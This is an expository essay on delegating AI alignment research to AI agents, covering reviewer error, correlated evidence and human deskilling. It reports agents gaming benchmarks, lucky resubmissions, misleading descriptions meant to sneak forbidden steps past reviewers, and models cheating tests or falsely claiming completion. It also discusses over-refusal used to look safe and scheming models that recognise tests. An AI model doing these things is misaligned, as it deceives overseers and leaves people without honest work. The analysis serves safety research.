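A reader with some background can follow this explanation, put it in her own words and conclude from it that the model should lie less, which are three of the six abilities on Hills's list. She could probably also draw a conclusion about a similar case, for instance that a model trained only on the false statements might start contradicting true ones.

The paper helps her much less in explaining a result. It was finished before training began, so it contains the agent's reasons for expecting the method to work, which may not be why it worked. Every other deception method came with reasons too, and all of them lost. The winning method also combined six kinds of training example and changed only certain parts of the network. Chen and colleagues report no experiment that removed these features one at a time, so a reader can't tell whether the paired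 statements made the difference.

An experiment on sycophancy came closer to this. Agents that could only train the model to imitate example answers closed at most 6% of the gap, however freely they chose the examples. Agents that could also train it to match the probabilities given by a frozen copy of itself closed 18.7%, and agents with no such restrictions closed 26.4%. There was only one run of each kind, but someone who knows these results has a reason, which the winner's paper alone doesn't give, to think the winning method worked because of its training objective and not its data.

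The papers also don't explain why the benchmarks are good evidence of honesty, the part of the argument Carla most needs to understand before a release.

The study reports no test of whether the write-ups gave human readers any of these abilities. AI models rated the methods for complexity and novelty, and for all ten failures the complexity ratings rose during the search. Even if every paper were perfectly clear, one person spending 20 minutes on each would need about thirteen working weeks to read all 1,601.

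The methods may also have been readable partly because they were conventional. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only ideas that an AI judge rated as surprising. The resulting method targeting power seeking did no better on the benchmarks but much better in the audits, while the one targeting sycophancy did worse in the audits. If unfamiliar methods sometimes work better, developers will have a reason to look for them, even though people will find them harder to understand.

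### Attempts to cheat

After each run, AI monitors searched the records of the agents' work, including their written reasoning, for cheating. They found it in 39 of the 1,601 cases (2.4%). In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, the training data imitated the format of a benchmark, and in eight, an agent tried to get a forbidden step past the reviewer by describing it misleadingly. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. No method that involved cheating became a reported winner, and the only one to reach a top three was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked well.

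The eight misleading descriptions matter most for oversight because the agents were trying to make documents meant to inform people less informative. The monitors caught these eight, but the 2.4% figure includes only the attempts that monitors recognised. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on a high score might tamper with the scoring or report only its best runs.

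### Which parts of the set-up mattered

In the sycophancy experiment, Chen and colleagues removed parts of the set-up one at a time. Without the shared forum, the agents' best score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Agents without internet access reached 29.4% with the survey of earlier research and 20.7% without it. Removing internet access alone did no detectable harm. The comparison used only one run of each version, and repeated runs of the same version differed by more than these gaps, so the differences could easily be chance.

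There is better evidence that the number of benchmarks mattered. One team tried to reduce prompt injection using a single benchmark and closed 71% of the gap on it. On two benchmarks the team hadn't used, its method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−12%). It also closed 69% of the gap on the hidden benchmark, so a researcher relying on that test alone would have missed the problem. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three teams each improved on their own benchmark, but their winning methods made almost no difference on the other benchmarks on average.

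Agents could also score well by making a model refuse more. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring version reached 48% on a combined measure of ten failures, and the best acceptable version 22%. Chen and colleagues rejected the highest-scoring version because it refused too many harmless requests. They had planned this check before the run, knowing that refusing is the easiest way for a model to look safe. People also chose the ten failures and read about 25 questions and 25 model answers from each candidate benchmark before accepting it. The agents' results were only as trustworthy as this human work, which required people to understand how a benchmark can mislead.

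### The earlier study

Four months earlier, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had given agents a problem that stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A strong model has to learn from a weak model's labels, which are often wrong. Researchers measure how much of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels this training closes. If the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong model would get 80% with correct labels, a strong model that gets 70% with the weak labels has closed half the gap and scores 0.5.

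Two of the human researchers spent seven days adjusting four known methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. Unlike the 28 researchers in the later study, the two humans could see their scores and try again, so this comparison is fairer, though it includes only two people.

The agents' methods did not always work in other settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method, which the agents found using a dataset of chat responses, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic calls the method used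 in that test the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. Someone who read only Anthropic's summary would therefore wrongly conclude that the agents' top method had failed.

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In mathematics, for instance, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak model. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. The researchers recognised the tricks as cheating because they knew what the task was for, which they couldn't have learned from the score.

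Wen and colleagues say that the agents' ideas "remain understandable to humans" for now, and that understanding and verifying the solutions took them far less time than proposing them would have. This is encouraging, but it is an untested impression from specialists who had just worked on the same problem. The researchers call some of the ideas "alien". One of these was to choose training examples partly by whether examples with similar internal representations in the strong model had the same label. They expect agents rewarded only for results to produce ideas that are hard to verify, and suggest training agents to be legible. Such training could backfire, as Google's penalty did, if it rewarded whatever satisfied readers.

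Human direction helped in this study. Agents that each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion made much faster progress than agents left to themselves, which soon settled on similar ideas. People also decided what to measure and worked out which high scores to throw away, and they still did both in August. The August result therefore did not leave people with nothing to do, although the newsletter Import AI (2026) described proposing directions as the only meaningful role they had played in this study.

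### Research without a benchmark

When research has a good set of benchmarks, an overseer can often rely on a method without knowing why it works. The overseer could try it on a new benchmark, run fresh audits and look for side effects. An overseer who delegates the search for methods then loses little of the understanding they need, as long as somebody understands the benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one, so agents have no score to improve. Other questions can't have a standard benchmark, such as whether the honesty tests were similar enough to ordinary use, which Carla has to decide. A developer could score the agents' arguments on this by whether reviewers accept them, but the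 agents would then be learning to persuade reviewers. The researchers found that the prompt-injection method was weak by trying it on other benchmarks with their own answers, but Carla has no other set of answers to check the reviewers' verdicts against.

Anthropic hopes that better ways of learning from a weak supervisor will eventually help train agents to evaluate work of this kind. As with Carlsmith's plan, methods that succeed on checkable tasks may fail on tasks that can't be checked. The researchers in the earlier study discovered that their second-best method failed on the coding problems only because they had the correct answers.

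## Whether reviewers can catch errors in results they cannot reconstruct

When nobody has the correct answers, an overseer depends on reviewers to notice that a result is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a safety assessment could be convincing but wrong even if no agent schemes, and they think it could pass extensive human checks. They set aside cases where nobody finds a way to align the next model, because people would then at least know they had failed.

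### How honest agents could mislead people

An honest agent here is one with no hidden goal, though it may still oversell its work or cut corners. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily. Bowkis and colleagues expect catching them to get harder as agents take on more hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

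They think research is full of these tasks, and cite the history of science as evidence. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, despite having little evidence for it. Physicists abandoned it only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. If someone in 1880 had trained an agent to write papers that physicists approved of, the agent would have learned to write about the aether even without intending to mislead them.

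A safety assessment involves at least two tasks of this kind. Researchers have to judge what proxies such as honesty tests show about the model, and they have to combine many pieces of evidence whose uncertainties are correlated. An assessment can therefore go wrong because researchers misinterpret an experiment, or because they combine correct results into an estimate that is much too confident.

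Human researchers make both mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why reviewers may find it harder to catch errors in research done by AI. The last column of the table is a judgement of how much it would help if reviewers understood every paper.

| Reason | How it hides errors | If reviewers understood every paper |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation pressure | Training rewards work that people approve of, so the remaining errors are the ones people tend to miss | Would shrink |
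| Alien mistakes | Agents make errors that no person would make and that reviewers don't look for | Would shrink |
| More correlated research | Agents with the same weights and training data go wrong in the same way | Would remain |
| Research volume | There are more errors and more links between papers, and less time for each paper | Would remain |
| Arguments people can't evaluate | The work uses concepts or learned patterns that people can't follow | Would disappear |

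Only the last reason is purely a lack of understanding. Understanding would also help against optimisation pressure, because a reviewer who tries to reconstruct a wrong paper's argument should get stuck somewhere. But she may feel that she understands the argument when she doesn't, like the owner of Grimm's refrigerator, and training on approval favours papers that make reviewers feel they understand.

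As an example of an alien mistake, Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer could follow the resulting paper's whole argument without looking at the file names. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model might detect a test from clues that no human reviewer would think to check.

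Correlation and volume concern how papers relate to one another. Carla could understand each of a thousand papers perfectly and still not know that a quirk of the agents' training had influenced which experiments they all ran, because no paper would mention it. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) illustrates the problem of volume with an imaginary system that writes 100 mathematics papers a day, 99 of them correct. A reader would have to check all 100 to find the bad one.

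In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe giving groups of coding agents a topic and telling them to make progress. Within weeks, the agents had produced more work in optimisation and physical science than the two researchers could review in several months. The researchers found no major scientific errors in the part they checked, but they can't say how much of the rest is right.

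### Ten studies with one shared assumption

A calculation with invented numbers shows how correct studies can together lead to a wrong assessment. Suppose an overseer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming. Agents then run ten studies. A model that isn't scheming has a 90% chance of passing each study, and a scheming model has a 45% chance. The new model passes all ten.

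If the studies are independent, the probabilities of ten passes are:

P(ten passes | not scheming) = 0.9^10 ≈ 0.349

P(ten passes | scheming) = 0.45^10 ≈ 0.00034

Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model is scheming:

P(scheming | ten passes) = (0.2 × 0.00034) / (0.2 × 0.00034 + 0.8 × 0.349) ≈ 0.0002

This is about 0.02%, or 1 in 4,000, which sounds very safe.

Now suppose that all ten studies assume the model can't tell a test from ordinary use, and that this assumption has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, a scheming model behaves well whenever someone tests it, so it passes each study with probability 0.9, like any other model. The figure for a model that isn't scheming stays the same, but the other becomes:

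P(ten passes | scheming) = 0.9 × 0.45^10 + 0.1 × 0.9^10 ≈ 0.0003 + 0.0349 = 0.0352

P(scheming | ten passes) = (0.2 × 0.0352) / (0.2 × 0.0352 + 0.8 × 0.349) ≈ 0.025

The probability of scheming is now about 2.5%, a hundred times higher. No study reported anything false. The error came from treating ten studies as ten separate reasons for confidence. More studies of the same kind hardly help:

| Studies passed | Scheming, if studies are independent | Scheming, if they share the assumption |
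|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.4% |

The figure in the last column never falls below about 2.4%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the case where the assumption is false, and in that case both kinds of model are equally likely to pass the studies. The ten passes also raise the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to about 12%, since a clean record is more likely if it is false.

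An overseer who knows what the studies assume has much better options than ordering ten more. If the model passed one further study that was just as informative but didn't rely on the assumption, the risk would halve to about 1.2%. Research on the assumption itself would lower the risk to about 0.3% if it cut the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1%. Carla could ask for either, but Ana would have no reason to because she only counts passes.

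Real dependencies are harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues point out that papers can be dependent as a group even when no two of them are correlated, so comparing pairs isn't enough. Many papers can also fail at once. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, for instance, reviewers could no longer rely on any paper that had assumed this was impossible.

One reader of the summary Bowkis and colleagues posted online compared this with the pricing of mortgage-backed investments before 2008. Analysts had used data from years when house prices only rose to estimate how likely loans were to default together. The reader doubts that a better way of combining the data would have exposed the problem, because all of it came from the same period.

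Another reader objected that people discount evidence from a doubtful source. They will know that some AI-made research is bad without knowing which, so they will change their minds less. Millions of AI-written papers might then persuade them only as much as thousands of human ones would, and the main harm would be wasted effort, with less overconfidence than Bowkis and colleagues fear. A careful overseer would probably discount the evidence this way, but she would still have to decide by how much. If she thought the shared assumption had a 1% chance of being false when the correct figure was 10%, she would report a risk of 0.3% instead of 2.5%, and she could not discover the error from the ten studies.

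### Whether more AI reviewers would help

A developer short of human reviewers might ask several AI models to review the same paper, but their opinions are correlated too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families of models judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. He compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts n correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

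effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Kohli measured an average correlation (r) of 0.39 between two AI judges' errors on his main set of questions, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Human judges were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which supports the claim that AI work is more correlated than human work, at least on simple questions about language.

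Choosing reviewer models from different developers somewhat reduces the errors they share. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labels for online shopping, errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. But the 21 judges were still equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. When a company's models review their own successors, the correlation is presumably closer to 0.53.

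### What reviewers have missed

Reviewers also miss many errors in human research. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an experiment in which peer reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors in a paper. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports 263 confirmed mistakes in 60 published papers on AI, 86 of them rated as more substantive. So AI-made research should be compared with human research, which also contains undetected errors.

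The post *Preparing for Automated Alignment* suggests testing safety researchers on faulty AI outputs without telling them which are faulty, since people who miss fairly simple flaws will probably miss subtler ones. In the closest experiment so far, reported in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a human expert planted the flaws. The 25 auditors, who had AI assistance, fully identified these flaws only 17% of the time and could not reliably tell flawed projects from sound ones. Honest agents don't design their errors to escape notice, so theirs may be easier to find. But the auditors knew that half the projects were flawed and had 90 minutes for each, which is more attention than most of an agent's output will get.

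There is more evidence on AI-written mathematics. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a checking system, OSVerify, and ran it on eleven OpenAI preprints. In each one, it found mistakes that OpenAI's own models had missed. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions survived revision. The same notes describe an AI-assisted proof in which OSVerify found a major error. After an AI model fixed that error, three more AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof.

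*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reaches a more favourable verdict on ten other OpenAI results. It examined 18 assessments and found no confirmed serious error in a main result. One reviewer reported an error that wasn't there, because the software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol and reversed the meaning of a formula. The assessments vary in depth, though, and one reviewer wanted a major revision because some passages were too compressed to check.

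These results suggest that AI-written proofs often contain mistakes that their producers miss, but that most of the theorems are true. This is less comforting for safety research. Mathematicians can often repair a flawed proof of a true theorem, but if researchers call a model honest because of a flawed test, repairing the test may reverse the conclusion.

In experimental work, how well reviewers catch errors may depend heavily on what they can see. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites Beel and colleagues, who found wrong or invented numbers in four of seven AI-written manuscripts. It also cites Luo and colleagues, who tested how well audits could find hidden flaws in the methods of AI-made research. On a balanced set of cases, where guessing would score about 50%, audits were right 53.7% of the time with only the manuscript and 81.5% with records of the work as well. A manuscript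 may not contain the evidence of its own flaws, whoever audits it, so reviewers should ask for the full records before going further.

Omissions are particularly hard to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI review systems. The best system found 71, and all of them together found 93. In the seven they all missed, he had deleted information. This is a bad sign for delegated alignment research, where agents decide which transcripts and failed experiments to mention.

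AI reviewers can still make human reviewers more effective. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that AI reviewers raised significant problems more often than the best human reviewer of a paper, though more of their comments were incorrect. A person can sort good objections from bad ones if judging a proposed error is easier than finding one. Nie and colleagues found that it is easier for AI models working on research-level mathematics. A model ranked a randomly chosen bad case above a good one 68% of the time when judging whole solutions, and 90% of the time when judging specific proposed errors.

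But mathematicians and safety overseers need to adjust such a system differently. Nie and colleagues wanted to keep rare correct solutions, so they allowed the system to reject at most 5% of them. Under that limit, their best version using a deliberately weak model still let through about 38% of the wrong solutions to research-level problems. A mathematician who reads the remaining solutions loses some time on the wrong ones. An overseer deciding on a release should prefer to reject many sound reports if that means fewer wrong ones reach her, even though the rejected work would have to be repeated.

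### Whether later research would correct the errors

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike gave iteration as one reason for optimism, since researchers can learn from a mistake and try again. Physicists abandoned the aether in roughly this way. Bowkis and colleagues agree that iteration has corrected many errors in science, but note that it works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to test. In alignment, they say, the correction might come only after a dangerous model had been released.

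Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, explains this as a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Someone who wants an AI system to make money can test it with imaginary investments, then real ones, and eventually by letting it run a company. Each test is riskier and more informative than the one before, but a failure in even the last may be survivable. Alignment research has no equivalent final test in which failure is survivable, and safer measures, such as whether reviewers like the research, may not track what matters.

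Iteration works for much of alignment. If a released model flatters its users or invents quotations, people notice, and the developer can change the next one. Developers also release models often, so each may be only slightly more capable than the last. People disagree about whether early failures will resemble later ones closely enough to show how to prevent the later ones. This may be true of flattery, but it is much less likely for a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do serious harm, because its predecessors may never have had one.

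An engineer who tests robots and other physical systems replied to Bowkis and colleagues that some of their fuzzy tasks can be made more exact. Testers can list the kinds of situation that matter, measure how many the tests cover, and add new kinds as they discover them. This would help Carla judge whether the honesty tests were varied enough. The engineer concedes that no such list can be proven complete, and that the method helps least when a system behaves differently because someone is measuring it.

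### Whether skill on easier tasks carries over

Developers could also train agents on tasks people can grade and hope the skill carries over to tasks people can't grade. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and developers hope it will then be good at designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. The two tasks seem closely related, but if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent may have learned only to predict the results of bad tests.

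Some people expect that training on enough checkable tasks will improve performance on fuzzy ones, and models have become good writers. Bowkis and colleagues reply that ordinary human feedback is enough to explain this improvement, because people can recognise good writing. They suggest testing the expectation on tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't. Researchers would train an agent using only non-experts' judgements and easier problems, then ask experts how well it did. Success would be evidence for the expectation, but as with the tests Carlsmith proposes, someone would still have to argue that the result applies to safety assessments.

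*Automation collapse*, an earlier argument from the AI Security Institute, explains why agents that generalise well would save people the work of designing safety methods, but not the work of deciding why the tests of those methods are good enough. If people accept a method designed by AI because the resulting models pass certain tests, they need a reason to think that an unsafe model would have failed. They can either work out that reason themselves, which takes the same sort of safety argument as a method designed by people, or let the agents supply it and check the agents' reasoning.

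### Condensing a body of research

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest a way to reduce how much people have to read. From time to time, an agent would condense a large body of research into a few new studies that capture its lessons. A second agent would see only these studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. More accurate predictions would earn the condensed version a higher score, and developers could train agents to raise that score. If a dozen studies let the second agent predict nearly all the findings of 1,600 papers, Carla could read those studies instead of the papers.

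Mathematicians have already done something similar by hand. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a partial result about the Riemann hypothesis, reported by Anthropic in August 2026, for which Claude produced about 31 million tokens of text (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). Human mathematicians condensed the argument, reviewers concentrated on particular gaps, and a proof checker verified the result. Nobody had to trust the discarded text, because the finished proof could be checked without it.

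A condensed safety assessment doesn't have this advantage, since its score measures how well it predicts the original papers' conclusions, even if those conclusions are false. If all 1,600 papers wrongly assumed that the model couldn't recognise a test, the highest-scoring summary would lead readers to the same mistake. The second agent might also learn from a summary that no person could follow, especially if that agent was a copy of the one that wrote the summary. Developers could reduce this problem by having people make some of the predictions.

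Asking an agent to pick out the most important existing papers would be simpler, but overseers would have to trust its choice. With new studies, people at least have a chance to judge the evidence themselves. A dozen are few enough for Carla to list each one's assumptions. If all twelve share an assumption, she will know which experiment to ask for next.

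## Whether people keep the ability to understand once AI does the work

Carla can spot an assumption shared by a dozen studies because she has spent years designing tests and seeing them fail. If agents design the tests instead, she may get out of practice, and the people who would have replaced her may never learn. She and her colleagues might also still believe they understand the research when they no longer do. A company could avoid one of these problems and still have the others, for example by keeping its experts in practice but training nobody to succeed them.

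### Experts who stop practising

The best evidence about experts comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that began using such a system in late 2021 but switched it off on some days. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. In examinations done without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

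A before-and-after comparison can't rule out that something else changed. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so most of the growths the doctors missed may have been less serious. A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors had lost skill in this way.

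A newer trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
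| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but the three who had found polyps least often before AI was introduced did few of the examinations in the last phase. When Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between doctors, almost none of the improvement remained.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a modest loss would fit both. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is compatible with odds of detection up to 24% lower after AI, and the Polish estimate with odds only 11% lower. AI also hadn't helped the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so they may never have come to rely on it.

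Looking for polyps is somewhat like reading transcripts for signs of deception, because both require noticing something rare that looks almost normal. It is much less like judging whether an argument holds. The doctors also kept doing every examination themselves, while a researcher who delegates a whole project gets no practice at it. Her skills might therefore fade faster than theirs, but neither study can show how much faster.

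### Newcomers who never learn

The evidence about newcomers is stronger because researchers can randomly decide who gets to use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had access to a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

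The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. They weren't significantly faster on average, although all of them finished both tasks and four people in the group without AI didn't. The difference in scores was largest on questions about debugging. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned to debug.

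Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they did.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% |
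| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then questioned it until they understood | 2 | 86% |

These groups are very small, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. Still, both the people who scored 39% and those who scored 86% let AI write their code.

Larger experiments with easier material found similar patterns. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had people solve fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and then removed the AI without warning for the last three problems. In their first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of these, and the others solved 74%. But some weak participants who should have been excluded stayed in the AI group because AI had solved the earlier problems for them. With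 585 people and a fairer exclusion rule, the difference shrank to 71% against 77%, or 0.20 standard deviations. The AI users who mostly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who asked for hints solved 76%. In a separate experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that later skill depended more on how much of the reasoning people had done themselves than on how often they had asked for help.

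Some of the loss of understanding may come from spending less time on the work. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that 85% of students who programmed without AI could accurately recall a line of their code straight afterwards, compared with 48% of those who used ChatGPT. The students without AI had worked for about 24 minutes, and those with ChatGPT for about 16.

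Shen and Tamkin's experiment is the closest to alignment research, since a new researcher constantly has to learn unfamiliar tools and find out why something failed. But it lasted about an hour, and the assistant only answered questions. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to cause a greater loss, because people who use them don't have to work out what to ask. Someone who learns little in her first hour may still catch up in her first year if her job requires it, but none of these experiments followed people long enough to find out.

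### AI as a teacher

AI can also help people learn, depending on how much of the work it leaves to them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews two trials with opposite results, each with about a thousand people. In Bastani and colleagues' trial, school pupils who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did 48% better than other pupils on the practice problems, but 17% worse in a later exam without it. A version of the tutor designed to support learning prevented part of this harm. In the other trial, people practised empathic communication while AI judged their attempts and advised them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, a very large effect.

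*AI Cosmos* (2026) tests a system that gives students programming problems and a place to write, run and debug their own code. In a randomised trial with 54 learners, both weaker and stronger students improved more with it than with an ordinary chatbot or one told to act as a teacher. All three groups had AI, so the trial doesn't show that AI taught them better than a textbook or a person. AI may also help with medical training. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors trained with AI later did better colonoscopies on their own than doctors trained without it, but the study included only six doctors.

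Heidari and Mohseni's two-part test allows this sort of tutoring, but for research they recommend that newcomers do the skill-building parts without AI until senior colleagues judge them competent. This default is sensible but may be stricter than necessary. A newcomer who designs an honesty test herself and then has an agent attack it would probably learn more than one who works alone.

An AI agent teaches best when it knows the right answer. It can mark a fraction problem or run a student's program, and it could mark attempts to find faults that somebody had planted in a model. It can't reliably mark a newcomer's judgement of whether a set of tests resembles ordinary use, because nobody knows the answer, and if the agent is wrong, the newcomer will learn its mistake.

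### People who think they understand

A researcher who knows that her skills are fading can ask for help or refuse to sign a report. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett worry about scientists who don't notice the loss. They describe three illusions that AI could encourage.

The illusion of explanatory depth is the belief that one understands something more deeply than one does. In the original experiments, by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, people rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, and their ratings fell after they tried to write out how each one worked. People overrate their explanatory knowledge much more than their knowledge of facts, procedures or stories.

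Messeri and Crockett also cite experiments in which people mistook someone else's understanding for their own. When people heard that scientists understood a phenomenon well, they said they understood it better too, though they had learned nothing about how it worked. People who looked up explanations on the internet overestimated what they knew without it, and students who answered test questions with AI overestimated their own knowledge. Ana could make the same mistake after hearing that the agents had fully explained why their method works.

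Under an illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists across a field believe they are testing every plausible hypothesis when they are testing only those that suit their AI tools. In alignment research, AI agents make rapid progress on failures that have benchmarks, as they did in Anthropic's studies. A developer who sees ten such failures shrink could easily mistake those ten for the whole problem.

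AI reflects its training data and the people who built it. Scientists with an illusion of objectivity think instead that it has no point of view, or that it can represent everyone's. An overseer with this illusion might treat several AI reviewers as neutral, and so trust their agreement even when it comes from a shared blind spot.

Messeri and Crockett offer good reasons to expect these illusions, but most of the experiments they cite tested members of the public. They call for research on whether expertise protects scientists. The Trio experiment gives mixed evidence about people with some expertise. The programmers who used AI reported learning less than the others, so they had partly noticed the difference. But they found the quiz about as hard as the others did, even though they got more of it wrong, which suggests they hadn't noticed all of it.

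### Why reliable answers discourage people from seeking reasons

Most of the people in Liu and colleagues' second experiment who had AI used it mainly to get answers, although it would have given them hints. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that people will do this more as AI improves. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Working out the reasons for an answer takes effort, so people do it mainly when they need to or when someone rewards them for it.
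2. A reliable AI gives them the answer without that effort.
3. The more reliable it is, the less they gain by working out the reasons as well.
4. So as AI becomes more reliable, fewer people will work out reasons.
5. A society in which few people do so gets worse at noticing errors, including the AI's.

Each person who stops checking may be acting sensibly. Suppose a mistake in a report would cost a company $20,000, and a day's checking costs $500 and catches half of all mistakes. If one report in ten contains a mistake, a check saves $1,000 on average (0.1 × 0.5 × $20,000), so it is worth doing. If only one in a thousand does, a check saves $10, far less than it costs. If the checker then gets so out of practice that she catches only one mistake in ten, a check saves $2.

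A mistaken release could do so much damage that spending $20,000 on checking would be worthwhile even if mistakes were extremely rare. But most of the damage would fall on people outside the company, so the company may not take it into account.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) develops a similar idea in an economic model. When a doctor works through a difficult case, she learns about her patient and also adds a little to general medical knowledge. If AI tells her what to do, the patient is still treated well, but the doctor adds nothing to that knowledge. In the model, once AI advice is accurate enough, general knowledge can eventually vanish, and beyond some point more accurate advice leaves people worse off. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that this happens only if people cut their effort sharply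 when AI meets their immediate needs. A developer can prevent such a cut among its own staff by paying some of them to understand the agents' results, whether or not this speeds up the next release.

Hila thinks the problem might partly correct itself. He assumes that AI models only pass on what people have already worked out, so if people stopped reasoning, knowledge would stagnate and they would have a reason to start again. This assumption no longer holds, since AI models now prove theorems that nobody had proved before. That makes stagnation less likely, but it also means people could get better answers every year while understanding fewer of them, with nothing in the answers to prompt them to start reasoning again.

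### Losses that science has survived

Scientists have long been giving up skills without obvious harm. Few researchers now calculate their statistics by hand, and few physicists could derive the results their instruments rely on. Perhaps people who regret losing the skills AI replaces are just attached to the way they learned to do science.

Heidari and Mohseni answer that when researchers stopped doing a task, the understanding behind it usually passed to other people. A biologist who can't explain what her statistics program does can ask a statistician. This is largely right, because somebody had to understand the calculation to write the program. But an AI agent can discover a training method without anybody understanding why it works. People can still study the method afterwards, but only if they decide to and somebody funds the work.

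They also point out that earlier tools automated single steps and left people to judge the results, while AI can do the whole cycle, including the criticism that would expose its errors. They say mathematicians came to accept the computer proof of the four-colour theorem partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand the program that checked the cases. An AI-written proof may not have a strategy that any person understands.

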